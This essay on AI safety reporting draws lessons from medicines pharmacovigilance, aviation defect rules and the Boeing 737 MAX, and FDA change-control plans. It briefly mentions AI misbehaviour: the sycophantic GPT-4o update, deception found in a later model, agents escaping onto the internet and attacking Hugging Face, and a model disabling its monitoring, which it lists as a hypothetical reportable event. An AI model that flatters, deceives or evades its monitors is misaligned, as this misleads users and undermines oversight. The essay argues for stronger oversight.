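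A new EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Most of it will not apply for another two years, and Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that the existing rules continue until then. The European Commission's original proposal would have kept the safety reporting rules much as they are, according to Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting*.

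### One drug's first six years

Suppose the EU and the US both approve a new drug on 1 January 2027, its first approval anywhere, and it goes on sale in both places that day. If the present default schedules continue to apply, the periodic reports fall due as follows:

| Year covered | EU reports due | US reports due |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 September 2027 and 11 March 2028 | 30 April, 30 July and 30 October 2027, 30 January 2028 |
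| 2028 | 9 September 2028 and 12 March 2029 | 30 April, 30 July and 30 October 2028, 30 January 2029 |
| 2029 | 12 March 2030 | 30 April, 30 July and 30 October 2029, 30 January 2030 |
| 2030 | 12 March 2031 | 2 March 2031 |
| 2031 | None | 1 March 2032 |
| 2032 | None | 2 March 2033 |

EU regulators get six reports on the first six years, and the US regulator gets fifteen. The next EU report has a data lock point of 1 January 2034 and is due on 1 April that year. By then, the data in the previous report will be at least 39 months old.

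On 15 May 2027 the company learns that a patient has died of liver failure. The label lists only raised liver enzymes, so an urgent report must reach the FDA by 30 May. Without the 15-day rule, the FDA might not have learned of the death until 30 July. If the label had already listed fatal liver failure, the rule would not have applied and the case would have gone into the July report.

In March 2031 regulators approve the drug for children. The FDA can order quarterly reports again. The EU can also shorten its interval, but changes to the EU list take effect only six months after publication. A change published on 1 April would apply from 1 October. A regulator that could not wait could request a special report on 1 April. If the data lock point were the same day, the company would have until 30 June to supply the report.

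### Setting intervals by risk

EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019) explains that the list sets a reporting interval and a data lock point for each active substance, based on what is known about its risks. The list is legally binding and overrides both the default schedule and the terms of a drug's marketing authorisation. Expert committees usually revise it every month, and EMA publishes the result. Companies can ask for a different interval, but they must give reasons, and the committees decide.

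The intervals vary widely. Egypt's regulator, the EDA, publishes a supplementary list that draws on the EU's, including entries the EU has since removed. In the EDA's *PSUR Supplementary List* (2024), lubiprostone, a treatment for constipation, needs a report every year, while mitiglinide, a diabetes drug, needs one every 13 years. The interval for fampridine, which helps some people with multiple sclerosis to walk, was three years in the EDA's *PSUR Supplementary List* (2023) and five years by March 2024. This change moved the drug's next data lock point from January 2026 to January 2028.

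It makes sense to ask for more frequent reports on a drug when the evidence at approval was thin. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) discusses a study of new uses of cancer drugs. Uses that regulators had approved without a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, were significantly more likely to need later changes to the label for common side effects.

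Label changes don't clearly show whether periodic reports work. A company may change a label because of an urgent report, a new trial or a periodic review, and often because of all three. A periodic report that leads to no label change may also have been useful if it ruled out a suspected risk. A regulator could learn more by recording which report first raised each concern and how long the label took to change.

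### Why AI reports should not become less frequent with age

Drug reports can become less frequent because the drug stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. If the same number of people take it every year, the statistical uncertainty about how often a reaction occurs falls roughly with the square root of the number of years. The second year of sales reduces the uncertainty by 29% and the sixth by only 9%, so regulators lose little by waiting longer for later reports.

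Few AI models last long enough for this to work. The first EU report on the drug in the example came more than eight months after launch, while Google replaced one of its Gemini Flash models after three weeks. Even a model that keeps its name may get more training or new tools, so evidence from January may not apply to the system in July. The longest drug intervals would be far too long for frontier AI. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 860-fold in 39 months.

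A drug is perhaps more like a company's whole range of models, which is what a risk report covers. The range lasts for years, but it keeps changing. Medicines regulators respond to change by returning to shorter reporting intervals. The FDA can do this after a major change, and Australia's regulator, the TGA, usually requires yearly reports for three years after it registers a drug or changes the registration. By the same logic, frontier developers should keep reporting at the shortest interval for as long as they release important new models every few months, rather than gradually reporting less often.

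A clean record is also weaker evidence for AI than for drugs. If a model completes a million runs without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion runs a year would produce 3,000 serious incidents. The estimate also assumes that future runs resemble past ones. That is reasonable for most patients taking the same tablet, but attackers look for requests that nobody has tried, and a model may behave differently once it has access to more important systems.

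Longer intervals might still suit a few models, such as those whose developers have published the weights. The published version stays the same, and evidence about it accumulates. But other people can modify their copies or find new ways to misuse them, so a regulator would need the power to shorten the interval again.

### What AI regulators could borrow

The common data lock point is the easiest feature for AI developers to copy. If every large developer reported on its position as of 31 March and 30 September, readers could compare the companies at the same moment. At present, two reports may differ only because one company chose a later date. METR's pilot similarly assessed four companies over the same month.

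A shared calendar would also help a company that reports to several governments. The drug guideline gives the example of a company that writes four six-monthly reports in two years. The company sends all four to regions that require reports every six months, and only the second and fourth to regions that require them yearly. Similarly, an AI developer could write quarterly reports, send all of them to California and every second one to the EU's AI Office, and add sections where the laws differ.

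With a common date, outside reviewers would get every company's report at once. The EU list avoids this by giving different substances different dates, which spreads out the work. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so being able to compare their reports is probably worth the busier review period. A common date also wouldn't cover a model that a company starts using the day after, so regulators would still need an event trigger for large changes.

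Someone other than the company needs to set risk-based intervals. California lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" for its summaries of internal use. A public list like the EU's for medicines could instead set an interval for each developer, and a regulator could shorten it when a company's models become more capable or its safeguards fail. Regulators would have to drop the six months' notice, because a company could replace all its models in that time. But the power to demand a report immediately would be easy to apply to AI, and the European Commission has already used its investigatory powers to demand documents from AI companies.

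The list of signals may be the part of the drug report most useful for AI. A concern stays on the list from one report to the next until the company has evaluated and closed it. AI companies often introduce a new model with a new document, and an unresolved problem with the last model can go unmentioned. If OpenAI had had to keep such a list, the deception it found in GPT-6.1 Astra would have stayed on it when the company published its report on GPT-6.2, until the company explained why the concern no longer applied.

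## Aviation: defect reports, inspection intervals and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation relies much less than medicine on long periodic reports. Airlines and manufacturers report individual failures within days, mechanics inspect aircraft after a set amount of flying, and most regular reports are statistics. Regulators must also approve a new aircraft design, and later changes to it, before it carries passengers. They approved the Boeing 737 MAX under this system, but two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart because a piece of software had become far more powerful than many of the regulator's staff knew.

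### Who reports a defect, and how fast

In the United States, manufacturers, airlines and repair stations must report defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer's duty is in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which lists 13 kinds of occurrence, including engine failures and flight-control faults that interfere with normal control. The FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024) describes the duties of airlines and repair stations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires a report and then, if there is a safety risk, an analysis.

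| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | A defect that has caused, or could cause, a listed occurrence | 24 hours after determining that it is reportable |
| US airline | A listed failure, or any other that it thinks endangers an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of the reporting day |
| US repair station | A serious failure or defect | 96 hours after discovery |
| EU pilots, engineers, mechanics and other staff | An occurrence that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
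| Their employer | The same occurrence | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Their employer, if it finds a safety risk | Preliminary analysis, then final results | 30 days, then in principle three months, after the staff member's report |

The manufacturer's 24-hour deadline is as short as California's for the most urgent AI incidents, but the 24 hours start only once the manufacturer "has determined" that a reportable failure occurred. New York's AI law has the same weakness. A manufacturer also need not report a failure if it determines that improper maintenance or use caused it. With a similar exemption, an AI developer could avoid reporting a large share of its incidents by blaming them on users.

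The 96-hour deadline can give an airline a week to report a failure. The 96 hours start at the end of the reporting day, which runs from 9 am to 9 am. If a part fails at 10 am on Monday, the reporting day ends on Tuesday morning and the 96 hours end on Saturday. Because that is a weekend, the airline may wait until Monday. The FAA lengthened the period from 72 hours in 2005, which reduced the number of follow-up reports. If some facts are still missing at the deadline, the airline must report what it has and add the rest later.

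Vague wording has been a problem in American aviation rules as well as in AI rules. An early rule covered any defect that endangered an aircraft or could have done so, and people complained that this was too ambiguous. The regulator added a list of specific events, which settles the common cases, and kept the general wording to cover anything not listed. A similar list for AI could include a model escaping an isolated test environment, disabling its monitoring or using an outside website to communicate with other agents. OpenAI would then have had to report the wiki incident, however its staff categorized it.

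Aviation also has periodic reports, which mostly cover patterns. As early as 1949, American rules called for immediate reports of hazardous faults and a monthly report of chronic ones, which might be dangerous only because they kept happening. Today, manufacturers of aircraft approved for extended operations (long flights far from a suitable airport) report monthly on the reliability of the worldwide fleet and its engines.

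Reports are only useful if somebody reads them. In 2011 the FAA cancelled its 1978 instructions for handling service difficulty reports and did not replace them until March 2024. Staff kept handling the reports from habit, but after a reorganisation their work became, in the agency's words, "very inconsistent". When companies began entering reports directly into a database, they bypassed the local FAA offices that oversaw them, so the FAA had to instruct inspectors to check the database. An AI regulator could easily have the same problem with confidential quarterly summaries, and nobody outside the regulator would notice.

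### A duty on staff as well as companies

The European rule places the first duty on individuals. A mechanic who finds a dangerous fault on 1 March must report it to the employer by 4 March, and the employer must tell the authority by 7 March at the latest. If the employer's analysis identifies a safety risk, preliminary results are due by 3 April and final ones, in principle, by 4 June. The authority must monitor the employer's response to the risk and step in if it is inadequate.

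Under a similar rule, the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 would have had three days to enter the incident in a formal reporting system. California protects employees who report violations but leaves them to decide whether to risk speaking up.

In return, the European Union bars authorities and employers from using the reports to assign blame. Employers may not punish staff over them except in cases such as wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The reports are confidential, but each country publishes at least one anonymised safety review a year.

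Confidential reports provide less openness than many people want from AI companies, and there are good reasons to want more. But staff are more likely to report their own mistakes if they won't lose their jobs for it. The public still learns about dangerous aircraft because regulators publish the orders that require airlines to fix them. An AI regulator could similarly keep the first report confidential and publish any orders it gave the company.

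### Counting use instead of days

Defect reports depend on somebody noticing a defect, so airlines also inspect aircraft at set intervals. They measure these intervals in flight hours, number of flights or calendar time, and an inspection is due when the aircraft reaches any one of the limits. Each measure corresponds to a different kind of damage. Engines wear as they run, the fuselage stretches slightly each time the cabin is pressurised, and metal corrodes even when the aircraft is parked.

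Suppose an inspection is due after 6,000 flight hours, 3,000 flights or 24 months, whichever comes first. A short-haul aircraft that makes 200 one-hour flights a month reaches the flight limit after 15 months. A long-haul aircraft that makes 50 ten-hour flights a month reaches the hour limit after 12 months. An aircraft in storage reaches only the calendar limit, after 24 months.

Many small American aircraft that carry paying passengers need an inspection every 100 flight hours, but a pilot can exceed that limit by up to 10 hours to reach a place where a mechanic can do the work. The extra hours then count towards the next 100. If Anthropic's testing rule had worked this way, finishing three days late in 2024 would have shortened the next interval by three days.

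An AI developer could count several things:

- **Users.** More users mean more people who might misuse a model or come to harm from it. This count misses models that only staff can use.
- **Tokens**, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers already meter these for billing, but a token spent summarising an email counts the same as one spent controlling a server.
- **Hours of autonomous work.** This is closest to the risk of an agent doing something harmful while nobody is watching, and it includes work inside the company. A faster model does more in each hour, though, so the meaning of the count would change over time.

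Bommasani and colleagues discuss the number of users as one possible threshold for AI rules. They advise policymakers to be ready to replace the measure, not just adjust the threshold's value, as the technology changes. That advice applies strongly to hours of autonomous work.

Suppose a company must report after its AI agents have done 20 million hours of autonomous work or after three months, whichever comes first. With 10,000 agents running all the time, it would log about 7.3 million hours a month and have to report after 2.7 months. With 100,000 agents, it would have to report about every eight days, which is far too often. A better rule might require a report each time the total hours doubled. That would mean about ten reports as the total grew from a million hours to a billion, and the three-month limit would still apply when use grew slowly.

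The comparison with aircraft inspections is limited because software doesn't wear out. But more use gives rare failures more chances to occur and brings more people looking for ways around the safeguards. A report triggered by the amount of use should therefore concentrate on incidents and on what people are doing with the model, since repeating the original capability tests would mostly produce the same results.

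Scheduling inspections by how much an aircraft is used also doesn't reveal design faults. The 737 MAX had its main fault from the day it entered service, and inspecting parts for wear would not have found it.

### Major changes, minor changes and old standards

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under its rules, a later design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. All other changes are major. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat nearly all of its investigation of the design, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

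Aviation rules sensibly treat a change as major unless it fits the definition of minor. American state laws on AI do the opposite, requiring a new report on an updated model only if it has been "substantially modified".

A second classification decides which safety standards apply. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes the rules in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A changed aircraft must normally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval, but the manufacturer can use older ones if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical.

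The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The FAA approved it in March 2017 against a mixture of standards, some dating from 1967. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, which worked well enough for separate changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems affected each other or how pilots would cope.

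Its members recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew and the people who maintain it. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a redesign or a new certificate. AI rules that let a developer assess each model by comparing it with the previous one can also miss effects on the whole system. A similar remedy would be to reassess the whole system after a certain number of updates.

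### How MCAS changed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, without a command from the pilot. Boeing needed it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it for flight at low speed with the nose high.

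The tail has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety assessment sent to the FAA gave a limit of 0.6 degrees, while the version in service could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, out of a maximum of just under 5. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so two activations could move the tail to its limit.

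Boeing made this change in 2016, about a year before certification. It also left MCAS dependent on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess it properly. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing's technical description lacked full details of when MCAS would activate and how far it could push the nose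 down. The FAA therefore had the information in one office and made the decision in another, much as the Australian government did with OpenAI's email about Medicare.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher. It blames the two MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which it found too close to the company. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that gathered about 600,000 pages of records. It describes a Boeing plan to downplay MCAS. Boeing also designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 would need only limited extra training, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt.

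That gave Boeing a commercial reason to present MCAS as a small change. Any rule based on the size of a change gives companies a reason to understate it, and that reason gets stronger as it becomes more expensive to call the change large. Requiring less detailed reports for large AI changes might therefore lead developers to classify them more honestly, though regulators would learn less from each report.

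Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee largely accepted this but argued that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed. The international review argued more mildly that rules are less likely to cover every situation as systems become more complex, so following all of them does not guarantee safety.

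An AI company could easily repeat the MCAS mistake. Suppose its safety report argues that its agents are low-risk because they work for at most two hours before a person checks the results. Six months later, a product team raises the limit to eight hours. The model is the same and the product team may never have read the report, but one of the report's main assumptions is now wrong by a factor of four. Because the report states the limit as a number, someone could have caught the discrepancy by comparing the planned change with the report.

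### The 132 days between the crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. This was clearly a reportable event, and the FAA acted quickly, issuing an emergency directive nine days later. The directive required a change to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the tail began to move on its own, but it did not mention MCAS.

The FAA also predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years, if nobody fixed the software. It let the MAX keep flying because it believed the directive would control the risk until Boeing finished a software fix. The FAA's analysis became public at a House hearing in December 2019.

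Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

Averaging the risk over decades probably made the danger seem less urgent. At one crash every two or three years, the chance of another within 123 days is only about 11% to 16%. The estimate for those months would have been much lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet. The FAA may reasonably have thought it had time, but the accuracy of its estimate depended on its assumptions about how pilots would respond.

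Those assumptions about how pilots would respond were weak. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault, and Boeing classed the result as catastrophic. The international review questioned whether existing standards for reaction times suit modern aircraft, where one fault can set off several alarms and startle the crew.

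A single crash is also weak statistical evidence that an aircraft is unusually dangerous. The review gives the worldwide rate as one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. A new aircraft with that level of risk would have about a 7% chance of at least one crash in its first 200,000 flights, and only about a 1% chance of two in its first 400,000. Regulators who wait for convincing statistics will therefore usually be waiting for a second crash. They need to rely more on evidence about the cause of the first, and by November 2018 the FAA knew that a faulty sensor could make the 737 MAX push its own nose down.

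For AI, this means that a fast incident report needs to be followed by a decision about how to respond. A regulator could say in advance that certain incidents will lead to a pause unless the company shows that its temporary fix works. Even a report in June 2026 on OpenAI's agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if somebody had then restricted the agents.

An AI model would often be easier to pause than an aircraft fleet. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, while grounding a fleet strands passengers around the world. Models with public weights are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

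### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that, like MCAS, can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

The law also requires a manufacturer to disclose any new information, or any change in the design or analysis, that would materially alter what it has already told the FAA. The FAA must set several points during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to disclose the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, whether or not it considered this a major change to the aircraft.

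The EU's code of practice for AI has a similar rule, but the American version is usually easier to apply, because the company has to judge whether a statement is out of date rather than whether an entire safety argument has been "materially undermined". Both rules still depend on the company noticing that something has changed. The fixed checkpoints help because the regulator asks about changes even if the company has volunteered nothing.

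### How far the comparison goes

The biggest difference is that aircraft need approval before they carry passengers, while no authority approves most AI models. When Boeing's description of MCAS went out of date, the FAA was basing its approval on wrong facts, but it had the power to withhold that approval. Customers, researchers and governments who rely on an out-of-date AI safety report have less power to demand a correction.

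It would be more practical for AI developers to classify their own updates than for a regulator like the FAA to classify each one before release. Developers would treat updates as major by default and keep a list of the ones they called minor, which a regulator or auditor could sample. The FAA took more than four and a half years to approve the first MAX after Boeing applied in June 2012, and it still missed the fault. A regulator that had to classify every AI update would either delay updates badly or approve them with little scrutiny.

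Aviation also has many more independent witnesses than AI does. Pilots, airlines, repair stations and regulators in several countries may notice a fault in a Boeing aircraft, and many of them have their own duty to report it. An AI developer often builds the model, runs it and keeps the only records of what it did. When the developer uses the model only internally, there may be no outsider who could report a failure. Businesses that build products on a model could take on part of the airlines' role, and they would have a reason to if they had to report serious failures to a regulator as well as to the developer. For internal models, the closest substitute is a reporting duty on individual employees, like the one European mechanics have.

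## Software that changes after approval: GPT-4o and AI medical devices

An aircraft manufacturer has to classify a design change as major or minor. AI developers often change models that people are already using without renaming them, and announce little or nothing. In April 2025 OpenAI made such a change to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

### Five days in April 2025

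OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users noticeably more, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday staff could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

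OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed their doubts. It had no launch test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and its safety tests focused mostly on deliberate misuse.

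The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. A reviewer who assessed each change separately would probably have approved them all.

A rule that requires a report for each new model would have missed the update, because GPT-4o kept its name. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, about one every ten weeks. The company describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It didn't proactively announce this update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, so outsiders had to work out what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny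 the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and compared them. Even if the claim is true, the comparison could reveal only changes to the prompt, not changes to the training.

A report on launch day might not have helped much, since it would have contained OpenAI's good test results. It would have been more useful if it had also listed what OpenAI had not tested and what the expert testers had said. OpenAI published both on 2 May, eight days after the release began.

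### What OpenAI promised about announcements

OpenAI admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. It promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Near the end of the same post, it made a weaker promise to "try to communicate" even subtle changes if they could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. The weaker promise would let OpenAI decide which changes are meaningful, a judgement it had just got wrong.

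Developers can announce an update in release notes, which describe it in a few lines, or in an addendum to a system card, which can add new test results. They can also offer dated snapshots, frozen versions of a model with the date in the name. Snapshots are the most useful option for outside researchers, who can test the old and new versions themselves. But people using a chat app usually get whichever version the company is running that day.

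Revising a system card, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is less helpful unless the old version stays online.

### What can change under one name

At least six things can change while a model keeps its name. The table compares three of the reporting rules from earlier sections.

| What changes | California: new transparency report | EU code: updated Model Report | Anthropic: off-cycle analysis |
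|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | If the change is substantial by the developer's own test | If the change materially undermines the company's justification | If the model becomes significantly more capable or, for internal models, riskier |
| System prompt | Unclear | If it materially changes how the model tends to behave | Probably not |
| Tools | Unclear | If they materially change what the model can do | Unclear |
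| Memory of earlier conversations | Unclear | Probably the same test as for tools | Unclear |
| Safety filters | Unclear | If the justification relies on them | No, but the next Risk Report must explain the change |
| Computing effort per answer | Unclear | If it materially changes what the model can do | Unclear |

The EU code covers the most of these changes, while changes to the weights are the only ones California's law clearly covers. Other changes can also be significant. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from its April update by changing only the system prompt, so a careless prompt change could presumably do similar harm just as fast. OpenAI also found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

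Neither law would clearly have required a report on the April update, even if both had been in force. OpenAI thought the change was subtle, so it would probably not have called it a substantial modification under California's law. Under the EU code, it could reasonably have argued that its justification still held because flattery has little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Ten small updates

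Developers can also make a large change through many small ones. Suppose a report is due only when a single update raises a model's risk score by at least 5%, and a company releases ten updates that each raise it by 3%. No update requires a report, but the score rises by about 34% in total, because 1.03¹⁰ is about 1.34.

The simplest fix is to measure the 5% from the last report instead of the last version, so that a company cannot avoid a report by splitting an update into smaller pieces. The first update takes the score 3% above the reported level. The second takes it 6.1% above, so a report is due, and later changes are measured from the new score. Anthropic's earlier policy added up changes in this way.

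A backstop report also limits the problem, less tightly but without anyone having to agree on a threshold. If the company releases one update a month and publishes each report without delay, the rules compare as follows:

| When a report is due | Reports in ten months | Largest rise before a report |
|---|---|---|
| One update raises the score by 5% | 0 | 34%, with no report yet |
| The score is 5% above the last reported score | 5 | 6% |
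| Every three months | 3 | 9% |
| Every six months | 1 | 19% |

Measuring from the last report also makes gradual change easier to detect. Suppose a model completes half of a set of 400 tasks, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. An update that improves the score by 3% would raise it from 50% to 51.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Ten such updates in a row would raise it to about 67%, well outside the margin of error.

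This works only if the company can still compare the two versions. Developers often change their tests, so they need to keep the last reported version and run the new tests on it too. The company also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy, so neither repair would have required a report.

### The FDA's plan for future changes

Makers of AI medical devices face a similar problem under stricter rules. A company that sells software for reading lung scans may want to retrain it every few months, but a significant change normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the median review in 2024 took 162 days. That is more than twice the roughly 70 days between OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o.

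Since December 2022, US law has let a maker ask for permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a planned change then needs no new submission, provided that it is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the plan should contain, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

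- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, says how often it expects to make them and states whether the software will update itself.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, and sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the update.
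- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another and describes their cumulative effect.

The impact assessment addresses the problem with GPT-4o, where changes that each looked good caused harm when combined. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified version, so the protocol also addresses small changes that add up over successive versions.

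The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any listed change that follows the protocol, recording it in its own files and telling users what has changed. A significant change that isn't on the list probably needs a new submission, and so does a listed change if the maker departs from the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one it specified, so it must submit the change for review.

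The plan therefore works as an event trigger with terms the regulator approved in advance. A maker that ignores the plan is breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the device.

### A patient monitor that learns something new

Another FDA example is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies.

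Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows this figure to fall by at most 2 percentage points from the original. Leaving statistical uncertainty aside, the maker can release a retrained version that detects 89% and gives far fewer false alarms without seeking new approval. If the next version detects 87.5%, it is only 1.5 points worse than the version in use but 2.5 points worse than the original, so the maker can't release it under the plan.

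The FDA then imagines that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. The maker wants to advertise this new ability, but the plan contains no tests for it, so the maker must file a new submission.

This last case most resembles a frontier model that unexpectedly gains an ability. But the monitor's maker notices the ability and has a commercial reason to tell the FDA, whereas an AI developer may not notice that an update has made a model better at hacking, and would have little reason to advertise it if it did. A similar rule for AI would have to cover what a model can do, whether or not the company sells it as a feature.

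### Fibresolve, a plan in use

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds another image-reading model and uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If lung capacity is missing, the software goes back to the first version.

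The maker, IMVARIA, had to show that the new version met the original targets, which were to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those without it. It also had to show that the new version was not more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
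|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed comfortably. On detection, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, within the 10-point limit. The results don't show that version 2 is better, since a gain of three patients on each measure could easily be due to chance. IMVARIA staff are also among the authors.

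The 10-point limit would be far too loose by itself. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, detection could fall from 41% to 32%, then to 23%, and each drop would be within the limit. The fixed target of 30% prevents the second drop. AI developers could likewise combine a limit on how much any update may change a score with an absolute level beyond which a new report is always due.

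### Errors that add up

Even a good test sometimes passes a harmful update. If a test passes 5% of harmful updates and a maker submits ten, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) compared approval policies in simulations. When the policy did not limit the overall error rate, performance regularly declined through a series of approved updates, which statisticians call bio-creep. Two policies that did limit the error rate controlled the decline and still approved most of the beneficial changes. The simulations show that the problem can arise and that better statistics can reduce it, but not how often it happens in hospitals.

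*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control errors only if the data stay statistically similar throughout. A hospital's scanners and patients change over time, but chatbot users probably change their habits much faster, and some deliberately look for weaknesses. A frontier developer would therefore have to renew its test data often as well as correct for the number of updates.

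### Few makers use the plans

Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The consultancy Innolitics, in its *2025 Year in Review*, counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%. The two counts used different methods, so the share may not have fallen, but there is no sign of rapid uptake. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and also found that most makers don't use the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS.

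Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to put the plans into practice. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, which helps explain the low figure for that year but not for 2025. Some makers may also have no updates in mind, or may prefer to wait until they know what they want to change. Writing a plan means doing much of the work for several updates before knowing whether any will succeed.

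Most medical companies didn't write a plan, even though doing so could have let them avoid a review of several months. This is a warning for AI regulators because frontier developers have less to gain from such a plan. In most cases, they can already release an update without approval.

### What doesn't carry over to general-purpose models

A device such as Fibresolve performs one task, and doctors can eventually find out whether its result was correct. The FDA requires planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan does not give blanket permission for "autonomous learning, new intended uses, or unrestricted model replacement". Frontier developers routinely add new uses and replace models, so a plan with the same limits would exclude many of their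 most important updates.

The larger difficulty is that developers can't set a pass mark for an ability they don't expect. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in 2024, it would probably have listed updates to the model's personality and promised to test mathematics, coding and harmful requests. The April 2025 update might well have satisfied that plan. More training can also improve many abilities at once, including some the developer wasn't trying to improve.

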